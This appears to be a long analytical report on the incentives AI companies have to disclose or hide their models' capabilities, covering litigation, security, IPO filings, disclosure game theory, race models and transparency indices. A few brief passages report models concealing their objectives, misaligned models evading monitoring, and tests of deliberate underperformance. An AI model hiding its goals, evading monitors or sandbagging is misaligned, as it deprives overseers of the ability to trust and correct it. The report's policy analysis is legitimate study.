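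The best evidence that an AI company has acted on this motive is a December 2025 WIRED report that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on AI's economic harms. WIRED cited four people familiar with the matter and said that at least two members of the economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, the economist Tom Cunningham, wrote in a parting message that the team was under pressure to act as the company's advocate. OpenAI disputed this account. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, had told staff that the company should still discuss hard subjects but also had to take responsibility for solutions.

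The companies' own publications don't fit the theory very well. A few months before the WIRED story, OpenAI released GDPval, a test of how well AI does the work of 44 occupations, in which a model from Anthropic came first. Anthropic has reported survey results showing that most of its own employees expect unemployment above 12% in 2030. A company determined to keep workers calm would be unlikely to have paid for that survey. Fear of a backlash may affect individual papers and the tone of press releases, but so far it hasn't kept the general message about jobs from reaching the public.

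### Findings that could end up in court

Suppose a company's tests show that a model sometimes gives dangerous medical advice, and the company releases it anyway. If the advice hurts somebody, the victim's lawyers can demand internal documents, and the test report will show that the company knew about the danger. In the US, this can help prove negligence and can support punitive damages, which courts add as a punishment. The company might have been better off if it had never run the test or written down the finding.

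Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20% chance that a model has a serious flaw and a 5% chance that such a flaw leads to a lawsuit. The lawsuit would cost the company $1 billion if it hadn't known about the flaw and $4 billion if it had.

- If the company doesn't test, its expected cost is 0.2 × 0.05 × $1 billion = $10 million.
- If it tests, finds a flaw it can't repair and releases the model anyway, the figure is 0.2 × 0.05 × $4 billion = $40 million.
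- If it tests and can repair the flaw for $20 million, the figure is 0.2 × $20 million = $4 million.

Testing is therefore worthwhile when problems are easy to fix, and a company is most tempted not to look for them when it has no good solution. Ways around safeguards are a difficult case, because Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to them.

The economists Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell studied a general version of this problem in 2012. In their model, firms allowed to withhold bad news investigate their products' risks more than firms that must publish whatever they find, so a duty to disclose can leave everyone knowing less. This result holds when firms pay for harm only if they were negligent, but not under strict liability, where a firm pays for the harm it causes whatever it knew and so saves no money by staying silent.

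The evidence that technology companies behave this way comes mostly from outside frontier AI. In September 2025 the Washington Post reported on documents about research on children's safety in virtual reality, which current and former Meta employees had given to Congress. After an earlier leak of internal research, Meta had suggested that staff avoid words such as "illegal" in their findings and involve lawyers in sensitive studies so that legal privilege would protect their messages. Meta called the employees' account a false narrative and said it had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues, including youth safety, since 2022.

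AI companies do publish some findings that could help someone suing them, such as OpenAI's report that its tests had missed failures in a model built for long tasks. Skipping tests is also legally risky, because a court may ask why a company didn't run a test that its competitors consider routine. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) includes pre-deployment testing among the areas where outsiders lack information, and suggests legal protection for independent testers. That would make it safer for testers to look for problems, but the company could still be sued over what they found.

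### Misuse and security

AI companies have long worried about misuse. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could write several paragraphs of convincing text. It published a paper and samples but held back the full model, fearing that people would use it to produce fake news and spam or to impersonate others. It released a small version immediately, larger ones in May and August, and the full model in November. By then two computer scientists, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, had trained their own version with about $50,000 of computing power. OpenAI said in November that it had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

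The public could read about GPT-2's abilities and much of its method from the first day but couldn't get the model, which was almost the reverse of what happened with GPT-4. The GPT-2 episode is often remembered as an embarrassing false alarm.

Anthropic limited the release of Mythos Preview in April 2026, as OpenAI had done with GPT-2, and it had a much better reason. According to Herrera and Nolan, the model could find unknown flaws in software that experts had examined for decades and then combine them into complete attacks. Releasing it first to companies that run important systems gave them time to repair their software. But withholding the strongest model offers only partial protection. Danny Jenkins, who runs the security firm ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a weaker Claude model to "completely ransomware a machine".

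Information about a model can be dangerous even when outsiders can't use the model. An attacker could immediately use a description of an unrepaired flaw. Charnock and colleagues add that detailed accounts of a company's monitoring could help people and misaligned models evade it. But a general description may be harmless. After the Fable episode, for example, Anthropic publicly explained how its filters work, including that it deliberately makes them block many innocent requests.

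### Telling security from commercial secrecy

Security is a more respectable reason for silence than profit, so companies have an incentive to apply the term broadly. Anthropic's proposed scale for rating ways around safeguards measures how far a technique takes an attacker beyond what existing tools can do, and outsiders can ask the same question about a secret. Stolen model weights would help an attacker a great deal, whereas a benchmark score would help little, although it might show which model is worth stealing. GPT-4's size would have been of little use to a spammer in 2023, but it would have interested a rival laboratory. If leaving it out was a safety measure, it was one only in the broader sense that helping other developers catch up might speed up a race.

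How long a company keeps a secret is also evidence of why it keeps it. Secrecy that protects people from attack should end when the danger does, for instance once everyone has installed the fix for a software flaw. OpenAI released all of GPT-2 within nine months of announcing it. But it still hadn't published GPT-4's size when it removed the model from ChatGPT in April 2025, long after rivals had built better models.

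Outsiders can also look at who gets access. Anthropic gave Mythos to Microsoft and Google, which develop competing models. That suggests it wasn't only guarding a commercial advantage, but both companies also sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, which weakens this evidence. Access for testers with no stake in the company would be more convincing.

A company can sometimes prove that it has found a software flaw without revealing the flaw before it is fixed. It can publish a hash, a short code computed from a file describing the flaw, and keep the file secret. Once the software's owners have repaired the flaw, the company releases the file, and anyone can check that it matches the hash. This takes almost no effort, so a company that says it has found hundreds of flaws but won't publish even a hash deserves some suspicion.

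An outsider can't use any of these checks to tell why a company hides its model's reasoning, because hiding it serves two purposes. It stops a competitor from copying the model cheaply, and makes it harder for anyone to build a copy without the original's safeguards.

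## When companies gain by talking, and what silence tells observers

A company that fears rivals, officials or lawsuits has reasons to understate what its models can do. But it also has to raise money, win customers and hire researchers, which is easier when people think its models are the best. Many critics of the industry believe that the pressure to impress is much stronger than the pressure to stay quiet. If they're right, much of what companies hide about their models is weakness, and the public hears too much about AI progress rather than too little.

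### The objection that companies exaggerate

The suspicion is reasonable because so much money depends on appearances. Anthropic (2026) priced its shares at $83 when it went public in November and sold about 956 million of them, while existing shareholders sold another 24 million. Before fees, every 1% that optimism added to the price was worth about $794 million to the company. Refusing to sell a model can also help. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April but kept it from the public. In *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO*, Nolan (2026) called this an unusual stance for a company preparing to list its shares, but one that could pay off in the long run.

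Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, Princeton computer scientists who wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, have made the most careful version of this objection. In December 2024 they argued that people should stop deferring to AI insiders, who have a commercial interest in what they say and a poor record of predicting the technology. They gave the example of Ilya Sutskever, who had a reason to say that making models bigger was the right approach when he was at OpenAI, which could afford the largest models. After he founded a company with much less money, he had a reason to say that this approach had reached its limits.

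In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor separate progress in AI methods from useful products and from widespread adoption, and they argue that adoption in particular takes decades. Their objection holds even if no one lies, because a company can publish an accurate score on a test that has little to do with anyone's job.

A critic of the coverage of Mythos Preview went further in 2026 and argued that people should read system cards as advertising, because each new model costs billions of dollars and has to attract billions more. The critic's best example was a hacking test in which Anthropic reported that Mythos could turn flaws in the Firefox browser into working attacks 72% of the time, compared with 1% for an earlier model. Enthusiasts repeated the figures. But Anthropic had run the test on an imitation of Firefox that lacked some critical defences, and Mythos nearly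 always relied on the same two flaws, which Firefox's developers have fixed. Without those two flaws, it fully succeeded only 4.4% of the time. The critic also suggested that Anthropic might have announced Mythos without selling it because the model wasn't ready and a share offering was approaching.

Some of the industry's claims have proved less impressive on closer inspection. For example, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% on a simulated bar exam. OpenAI hadn't invented the score, but the researcher Eric Martínez showed in 2024 that the percentile appeared to come from a favorable comparison with people who took the exam in February, many of whom had failed it the previous July. He estimated that GPT-4 was below the 69th percentile of July's candidates and at about the 48th percentile of those who passed. On the essays, the part closest to a lawyer's work, it beat only about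 15% of those who passed.

Sceptics have also dismissed claims that turned out to be true. In November 2024, while the press was reporting that AI had hit a wall, Sam Altman posted "there is no wall" and offered no evidence. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the industry, had just declared that language models had reached the point of diminishing returns, and Altman's claim was easy to discount because he sells them. Five weeks later OpenAI announced o3, and models have improved greatly since. Altman presumably knew about o3 when he wrote the post. But the post couldn't convince anyone who didn't already trust him, because the head of a company that had hit a wall would have had good reason to write the same thing.

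The evidence on Mythos gives some support to both camps. The 72% figure was fragile, but the UK's AI Security Institute, which has nothing to sell, also found the model very good at hacking. Anthropic also put a model of about the same quality on sale two months later, and the critic never denied that Mythos was an improvement. Frightening people to sell to them would be an odd strategy for a firm with so many business customers, and Anthropic's warnings probably helped bring about the export controls in June. The company has also admitted mistakes that outsiders would have struggled to discover, such as accidentally training a model in a way that put pressure on its written reasoning.

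Sales are harder to exaggerate than test results. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year. The critic answered that AI companies heavily subsidise their products, so revenue overstates what the products are worth. This objection is less convincing now, since Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and its loss in the third was only about 3% of revenue. But revenue measures what customers will pay for released models, so it doesn't show how good the unreleased ones are.

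### What Anthropic told investors

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must first describe its business and risks in a prospectus. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which contains its prospectus, became public on 26 October. About 94 of the filing's roughly 300 pages deal with risks, according to *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". It also said that its models increasingly perform its own research, including safety research, and have become better at concealing their objectives. For these reasons, it said, its ability to measure how well the models follow its intentions "may decline".

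The most important passage about unreleased models came a week later, in an amendment. Anthropic wrote that, based on its internal estimates and its expectations for future models, it "may imminently meet" its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". The definition comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. 金融界's *Anthropic警告：AI可能很快进入自我加速阶段，等人类察觉或为时已晚* (2026), a Chinese financial news report, explains that AI can meet it either by doing the work of an entire research team at a similar cost or by at least doubling the pace of progress.

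凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), another Chinese report, translates more of the passage. Anthropic had decided that no existing model crossed the threshold, although it was still evaluating the data. It was considering changing its policy to keep humans in charge of developing frontier models. It admitted that it had once failed to notice in time that its own research had sped up greatly, and said this could happen again.

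The warning includes no model name or test score. Kaplan published the score of Anthropic's strongest internal model on 4 December, 15 days after the shares began trading.

Under Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933, investors can sue if a company's registration statement misstated an important fact, or omitted one that the law required or that readers needed in order not to be misled. They don't have to prove that the company meant to deceive them. Damages can't exceed the offering price, which is about $83 a share, or $81.3 billion for 980 million shares. If the share price fell to $60 because of something Anthropic had wrongly omitted, buyers could claim up to $23 a share, or about $22.5 billion.

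A boast in a prospectus is therefore far riskier than one on social media, and silence is risky too. If Anthropic had expected a new model to trigger the company's safety rules and so affect what it could sell, a court might well have decided that investors needed to know. The law may also explain the admission about the missed acceleration, because American courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as hypothetical when it has already come true.

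But the law restrains boasts much more than warnings. Investors rarely sue a company for alarming them too much, so lawyers add warnings freely, and 94 pages of risks are poor evidence that any particular one is likely. The sentence about imminent acceleration is also unusual because it can be both a warning and a boast. A company whose AI is about to double the pace of research sounds dangerous, but also like a good investment. 凤凰网 notes that sceptics might read the claim as promotion. Before the amendment, Mowshowitz (2026) had made the opposite complaint in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, that Anthropic was playing down the danger to sound like a normal company, even though its core business plan was to have AI develop AI.

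These laws also protect only investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, objects that the filing says little about the risks to everyone else. A company has to disclose in its prospectus that a model can help somebody build a weapon only if that matters to people buying shares. The strictest rules also cover only the offering. Under the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Macquarie v. Moab Partners*, investors can't use the main antifraud rule to sue a company for pure silence, although they can still sue over half-truths.

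Privately held AI companies have fewer duties to disclose than listed ones, but they still can't legally lie to investors. In April 2025, US prosecutors charged the founder of Nate, a shopping app, with fraud. They said he had raised more than $40 million by claiming that AI completed customers' purchases, when workers in the Philippines were completing them by hand.

### When silence means weakness and when it means strength

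In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied what observers should conclude when a firm says nothing, assuming that firms can prove what they know at no cost and that observers reward good news. The best firm discloses to set itself apart. Observers then know that the silent firms aren't the best, so the next-best firm discloses too, and this continues until only the worst firm has nothing to gain by disclosing. Economists call this process unraveling. In 1983 Robert Verrecchia showed that it stops partway if disclosure is costly.

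Suppose a company's capability, x, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and only the company knows it. The company can prove x to everybody or say nothing, but it can't lie. Its payoff is the observers' estimate of x, minus a loss c if it discloses. That loss might come from legal advice, staff time and leaked technical details.

If companies below some threshold t stay silent, observers place a silent company in the middle of the range from 0 to t, at t/2. A company exactly at the threshold must do equally well either way:

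t − c = t/2, so t = 2c

With c = 0.1, the weakest fifth stay silent. A company at 0.15, for example, would get 0.05 by disclosing and 0.1 by staying silent. As c falls towards zero, the silent group disappears, which is Grossman and Milgrom's result.

The answer flips if the observers who matter are rivals and regulators, who make the company lose k for every unit of capability they think it has. Weak companies now want to prove how harmless they are, and strong ones want to hide. If those above t stay silent, observers place a silent company halfway between t and 1, at (1 + t)/2. At the threshold:

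−kt − c = −k(1 + t)/2, so t = 1 − 2c/k

With c = 0.1 and k = 1, the threshold is 0.8 and the strongest fifth of companies stay silent. Doubling k cuts the silent group to the strongest tenth. Harsher punishment surprisingly leads more companies to talk, because it also hurts a moderately strong company more to be lumped in with the strongest.

Real companies face both pressures. If investors and customers pay r for each unit of apparent capability while rivals and regulators take away k, which companies disclose depends on the difference between r and k. With r = 1, a disclosure cost of c = 0.1 and k = 0.5, companies with capability below 0.4 stay silent. With k = 1.5, those above 0.6 stay silent instead. If r and k differ by less than 0.2, no company discloses, because even the most or least capable one would gain less than the 0.1 that disclosing costs.

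Punishment may also begin abruptly, as the American restrictions of summer 2026 seemed to. Suppose observers reward capability, but a company that proves it is above 0.9 loses a full point because the government steps in. Every company above 0.9 then keeps quiet, which raises observers' estimate of a silent company to (t²/2 + 0.095)/(t + 0.1). Setting this equal to t − 0.1 gives t² = 0.21, or t ≈ 0.46. The silent group at the bottom more than doubles, from 20% to 46% of companies, because silence is no longer a sure sign of weakness.

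In all these cases, observers' estimates are right on average. When the strongest fifth hide, observers place them at 0.9, which is their true average. Secrecy alone therefore can't make people underestimate AI capabilities on average if they know a company has something to hide and understand its reasons.

### When nobody knows whether there is anything to reveal

In 1985, Ronald Dye studied a situation in which observers don't know whether a company has information to disclose. In AI, outsiders might not know whether a company has finished testing a new model, and a company that hasn't finished can't prove that it hasn't.

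Take even odds that a company has a result to disclose, and let disclosure be free. If observers reward capability, companies with results below t stay silent, alongside all the companies with no results. The companies with no results make up half of the total and have an average capability of 1/2. Those hiding a result make up t/2 of the total and have an average capability of t/2. At the threshold, a company must be indifferent between proving t and accepting the estimate for silent companies:

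t = (1/2 × 1/2 + t/2 × t/2) / (1/2 + t/2)

This simplifies to t² + 2t − 1 = 0, so t = √2 − 1, or about 0.414.

If observers punish capability at the same rate, the companies that hide results are those above t. They make up (1 − t)/2 of the total, with an average capability of (1 + t)/2. The equation becomes:

t = (1/4 + (1 − t²)/4) / (1/2 + (1 − t)/2)

This simplifies to t² − 4t + 2 = 0, so t = 2 − √2, or about 0.586.

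| What observers do | Cost of disclosing | Chance of having a result | Companies that hide a result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward capability | 0 | Certain | Almost none |
| Reward capability | 0.1 | Certain | Below 0.2 |
| Punish capability | 0.1 | Certain | Above 0.8 |
| Reward capability | 0 | 1 in 2 | Below 0.414 |
| Punish capability | 0 | 1 in 2 | Above 0.586 |

In Dye's case, 41% of the companies with results hide them even though disclosure costs nothing. When a company is silent, an observer should put the chance that it is hiding results at about 29%. When observers punish capability, the companies that hide results have an average capability of 0.793, but observers estimate it at 0.586. Of all the results from these models, this one comes closest to the complaint that the public underestimates what AI companies have.

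It also means people can learn something useful just from knowing that a model exists. If the chance that a company has a result rises from 1 in 2 to 9 in 10, the share of results that companies hide falls from 41% to 24%. A leak or an outside tester's chart can therefore put pressure on a company even if it gives no details about what the model can do.

### What the models leave out

Companies run many tests and choose which results to publish, so they can disclose only part of what they know. If a company runs 20 equally good tests of one model, each with a random error whose standard deviation is 3 points, the best result will overstate the model's ability by about 5.6 points on average, even if the company reports it truthfully.

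Another assumption of the models is that outsiders can verify whatever a company discloses. Sometimes they can do so within hours. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, posted that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that lists the problems, explained that GPT-5 had found existing papers containing the solutions, and Weil deleted the post. Outsiders can't run that kind of check on a model that only the company's staff can use.

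Real people may be less suspicious of silence than the observers in the models. Ginger Zhe Jin, Michael Luca and Daniel Martin had volunteers play a disclosure game and reported in 2021 that players weren't sceptical enough when information was missing. Suppose observers punish capability, disclosure costs 0.1, and the public assumes a silent company is average, at 0.5, without considering why it is silent. Every company above 0.4 then stays silent, whereas only those above 0.8 would if the public did consider the reason. The silent companies average 0.7, so the public underestimates them by 0.2 on average.

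Companies also talk to several audiences at once, which can make an unproven claim more believable, as Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons showed in 1989. A company that tells investors in private that its AI will soon do its own research has a strong reason to exaggerate. If it makes the same claim in public, regulators hear it too and may respond with restrictions, which gives the company a reason not to exaggerate. Anthropic's public statement about imminent acceleration therefore deserves a little more trust than a private sales pitch would. How much more depends on how seriously the company takes the threat of regulation.

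When a company has several audiences, its silence can also mean opposite things. OpenAI, for example, has published no benchmark scores for its November model. The scores may be disappointing if OpenAI was thinking mainly of investors, or alarming if it was worried about the government. It may also not have finished the tests.

### Do companies publish the conclusion and keep the evidence?

The complaints about hype and secrecy could both be right if companies publish striking conclusions but withhold the evidence. This would let them impress investors without giving rivals much to copy.

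Claims about AI speeding up AI research fit this description well. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter, on average, as they did from 2021 to 2025. Readers can't see the records behind that figure, and more code doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. METR estimated the acceleration in Anthropic's model scores at 1.9 times, far below eightfold. METR has seen more of the evidence than the public has, though its report contains redactions. The passage in the prospectus about imminent acceleration also fits, since investors received a conclusion about future models without the estimates behind it.

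Claims about released models fit this pattern much less well. The critic found the weakness of the 72% figure in Anthropic's own account of the test. The 244-page system card for Mythos reports that the model did significantly worse on the benchmark questions it was least likely to have memorised. In both cases Anthropic published the unfavourable evidence, but enthusiasts repeated only the headline results. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an even clearer exception because anyone can check it, although a finished proof doesn't show how many attempts the model needed.

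Companies therefore seem to publish more evidence when outsiders could check the claim anyway. This may be because records of internal research are more useful to rivals than test scores for a product already on sale. Some claims about internal research may also be weaker than they sound. Readers who see only the published conclusions can't tell these explanations apart.

### When the audience is a rival

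Ignorance about AI progress isn't always harmful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) describes a race in which disaster becomes more likely when the teams know how far each has got.

Each team in their model has a random capability and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its progress is its capability minus s. The team with the most progress builds the first powerful AI, which causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. Teams value their own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures enmity.

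Suppose two teams can both see that one leads by d, and the leader chooses safety level s. To overtake, the trailing team has to cut its safety to just below s − d, so its payoff from winning is about s − d. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e)s, where e is the fraction of the payoff a team loses when its rival wins. The trailing team will therefore overtake if the leader's safety exceeds d/e, so a leader with a tiny lead can stay ahead only by taking almost no precautions.

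Information can greatly increase the risk of disaster. With two teams, complete enmity (e = 1) and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that doesn't know where it stands gains little from a small cut in safety, because the difference in capability will probably decide the race anyway. But if two teams can see that they are almost level, they know that a small cut could decide the race.

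Even under these rules, knowing about a rival can lower the risk. If capabilities run only from 0 to 1 and enmity is 0.5, the risk is 56% when teams know only their own capability and 42% when they know both teams' capabilities. In both examples the risk is lowest when teams know nothing about either capability, but AI companies do know about their own models' capabilities, so their practical choice is whether to reveal those capabilities to others.

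The result also depends on the strong assumptions that there is one prize, that teams choose their safety level once and can't negotiate, that every precaution slows a team down, and that nobody outside the race can intervene. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) disputes the related assumption that racing is each side's best choice whatever the other does, arguing that racing isn't in a country's own interest and makes its opponents more likely to race. If that is right, evidence that a rival is holding back could make a race less intense.

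*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) suggests that a team's position matters too. In the experiment, pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development, and falling behind pushed players towards unsafe choices. Players can respond this way only if they know they are behind, which supports the worry about sharing information. But players who took risks endangered only themselves, whereas in Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's model a disaster ruins everyone.

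Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's race model includes rivals but no voters or regulators, which is its most important omission for public awareness. A test score that leads a rival to hurry could also persuade a government to slow both companies down. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) argues that racing is likely to promote secrecy, which makes it harder to have a robust public debate about the risks.

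## How disclosure has differed between companies

All frontier developers have to impress investors and compete with rivals, but some disclose far more than others. OpenAI has published how much its researchers spend on AI agents each day, while xAI launched a flagship model in 2025 without any report on its safety tests. Comparing companies helps to show how much nondisclosure comes from shared pressures and how much is each company's own choice.

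### How the Foundation Model Transparency Index works

Researchers at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT compile the Foundation Model Transparency Index. (A foundation model is a large model that people can adapt to many tasks, and many are well behind the frontier.) A company can earn one point on each of 100 indicators, which cover information it could make public, such as how much data it trained the model on. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) divides the current indicators into three groups: 34 cover the resources that go into a model, 30 the model itself, and 36 what happens once people use it.

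The researchers ask each company to write a report that answers all 100 questions about its flagship model. If an important company declines, the researchers write the report from public documents. In 2025 they also had an AI agent search for anything they had missed. Two researchers then score every answer independently. They agreed 89.4% of the time in 2025 and settled the other cases by discussion.

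Companies see their draft scores and can correct or add to their answers before publication. This stage raised the average 2025 score by almost ten points, so the index partly measures how much effort a company puts into replying. The index gives points for disclosure whatever the content, so an alarming test result earns the same point as a reassuring one.

### Three years of scores

The first Foundation Model Transparency Index, published in October 2023, scored ten companies, and their average was 37. A chart in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* shows Meta's Llama 2 at the top and Amazon's Titan Text at the bottom. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, published in May 2024, applied the same indicators to 14 developers, and the average rose to 58.

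Much of that rise came from a change of method. Companies had begun writing their own reports, in which they disclosed new information for an average of 16.6 indicators each. In the latest edition, from December 2025, the average fell to 40.7 across 13 companies. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14 each.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Points on capabilities, 2025 (of 4) | Points on risks, 2025 (of 5) |
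|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 | 3 | 5 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 | 2 | 2 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 | 3 | 3 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 | 1 | 3 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 | 1 | 1 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 | 2 | 2 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 | 1 | 3 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 | 2 | 1 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 | 2 | 0 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 | 1 | 0 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 | 0 | 0 |
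| xAI | – | – | 14 | 1 | 0 |

### How much of the fall was real

Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025) reported a 17-point fall in the average transparency score. The nine companies scored in both years fell from an average of 55 in 2024 to 49 in 2025, which accounts for only about a third of the drop. The rest came from changes in which companies were scored. The five that left the list had averaged 63, and the four that joined (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI) averaged 21.5.

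Even the six-point fall is hard to interpret, because the indicators changed too. The researchers kept nine of the 100 indicators unchanged, derived 36 from old ones and wrote 55 new ones. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for clearly describing several capabilities, even incompletely, but in 2025 it had to list the capabilities it had specifically trained the model for. A few became easier. For example, companies had to name only their five largest sources of data instead of all of them.

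Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to write their own reports, down from 74% a year earlier. One that declined said its team was too busy, and another said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Companies that wrote their own reports in 2025 averaged 54 points, while those that left it to the researchers averaged 25. Part of the gap exists because only the company knows some of the answers. But the companies that declined also did somewhat worse on six indicators that outsiders can check without help, so they seem to be more secretive in general. Anthropic, which declined, scored 46, by far the highest in that group.

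The best evidence of a real decline in disclosure comes from the indicators whose criteria stayed the same. In 2024 OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as the provider of its computing power, but in 2025 it gave no answer. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing how much data it used. Meta listed the dangerous behaviours it trained Llama 2 to avoid, but it published no such list and no technical report for Llama 4.

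Mistral's 37-point drop is at least partly due to a change in its flagship, from a model that anyone could download in 2024 to a closed one by 2025. Meta and OpenAI clearly became more secretive. The drops of two to nine points at Amazon, Anthropic, Google and AI21 Labs are small enough that stricter questions could explain them.

### Four points out of a hundred

A company's total says little about how open it is about its models' abilities, because only four of the 100 indicators concern capabilities:

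- Does the company say which abilities it deliberately trained the model for? Seven of the 13 companies did.
- Does it test the model's abilities before release and publish the results at launch? Twelve did, and only Midjourney didn't.
- Does it publish the code and prompts that outsiders would need to repeat the tests? Only AI21 Labs and IBM did.
- Does it measure how many of the test questions were in the training data? None did, so nobody outside can tell how far a high score reflects memory.

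Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI each earned one of the index's four points on this subject, although Anthropic's total score is more than three times xAI's. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba did slightly better because they listed the abilities they had trained for.

Companies disclosed less about their models' risks than about their capabilities. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI tested their models' risks before release and published the results at launch. Wan and colleagues suggest that good benchmark results help to sell a model, whereas publishing a risk could help someone sue the company. This pattern fits better with companies showing off most abilities and saying less about those that could hurt people, such as hacking, than with companies simply hiding what their models can do.

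All the indicators are about a flagship model the company has already released, so a developer could score 100 while keeping a far stronger model to itself. The index comes closest to covering unreleased models with one point for describing the stages of a release and another for publishing a roadmap of future models.

### Why the large companies sit in the middle

Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46 in 2025. All five belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. Wan and colleagues considered whether the Forum coordinates what its members disclose, and know of no evidence that it does. They think large companies want to avoid an embarrassingly low rank but gain little from a high one.

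OpenAI and Anthropic got the same result on 85 of the 100 indicators. Anthropic alone earned the point on 13 of the others, and OpenAI alone earned it on two, which concerned the deletion of users' data and rewards for people who report flaws.

The five companies' wish to protect trade secrets may explain their disclosure practices as much as their concern for reputation does. They scored considerably lower than the others on disclosing how they build their models, the area where they compete most directly, and slightly higher on disclosing usage policies and similar matters. Anthropic cited competition and intellectual property as its reason for withholding an answer on 27 indicators. Google argued that competitors or attackers could combine figures for computing power with other details to work out its methods.

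Companies apply the security argument inconsistently. Anthropic and Google both earned the point for describing how they protect their models from theft, although silence might seem easier to justify on that subject.

### Late and missing system cards

The index measures disclosure only once a year, so it can miss whether companies release information in time. System cards are a better test of timing, and three launches in 2025 led to disputes over them.

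Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but didn't publish a model card until 16 April, and the first version was only six pages. Google said the launch was experimental and that it publishes a model card when a model becomes generally available. That distinction would have meant little to people already using the model. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking an international safety pledge.

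OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card. A spokesperson said that it wasn't a frontier model and so didn't need one. This was defensible, since OpenAI already sold stronger reasoning models, but it left the company to decide which models count as frontier models. Two months earlier, OpenAI had launched Deep Research, an agent that writes long reports from online sources, about three weeks before publishing its system card.

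xAI's case was the most serious. Grok 4 came out on 9 July 2025 as the company's best model, and xAI claimed record benchmark scores for it. Samuel Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, called it "reckless" to launch the model without documenting any safety tests. xAI published a model card on 20 August, six weeks after the launch.

All three companies published benchmark scores on launch day, so anyone could find out how good the models were at mathematics or programming. The missing information was about how the models behaved and whether they could help with weapons or cyberattacks. A late system card is therefore a serious failure of safety reporting, but it does little to explain why the public would underestimate AI in general.

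Chinese developers tend to disclose different information from American ones. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, it also published a paper on how it had trained the model. The leading American companies no longer provide this information. DeepSeek added a detailed safety assessment only in September, when *Nature* published a revised version of the paper. In the meantime, anyone could download R1 and run whatever tests they liked. Open weights are in that sense the fullest disclosure of a model's abilities, but outsiders have to wait until the company decides to release the model.

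Google's practice has since changed a lot. *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon* (Schenck, 2026) reported on 30 September that a small group of testers, chosen mainly for work on cyber defence, had access to Google's next frontier model. Two weeks later, *Gemini 4 Argon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) announced wider access for consumers and businesses. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) described the company's approach to safety the same day.

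Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), also from October, is more than 90 pages long. It covers weapons, hacking, manipulation and loss of control, and includes sections on outside testing and on whether the model might deliberately underperform. The report is far longer than the six pages of April 2025, though length is only a rough measure of candour.

### OpenAI's reports on its own research

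Beyond system cards, which each cover one model, OpenAI has said more than its competitors about how AI is changing work inside the company, which is the hardest part of AI progress for outsiders to observe.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, says the company has built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By mid-August, the median member of the research organisation was using more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices, and the top tenth were using more than $7,000. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour workdays for every day of human work, whereas until June they had worked less than the humans did.

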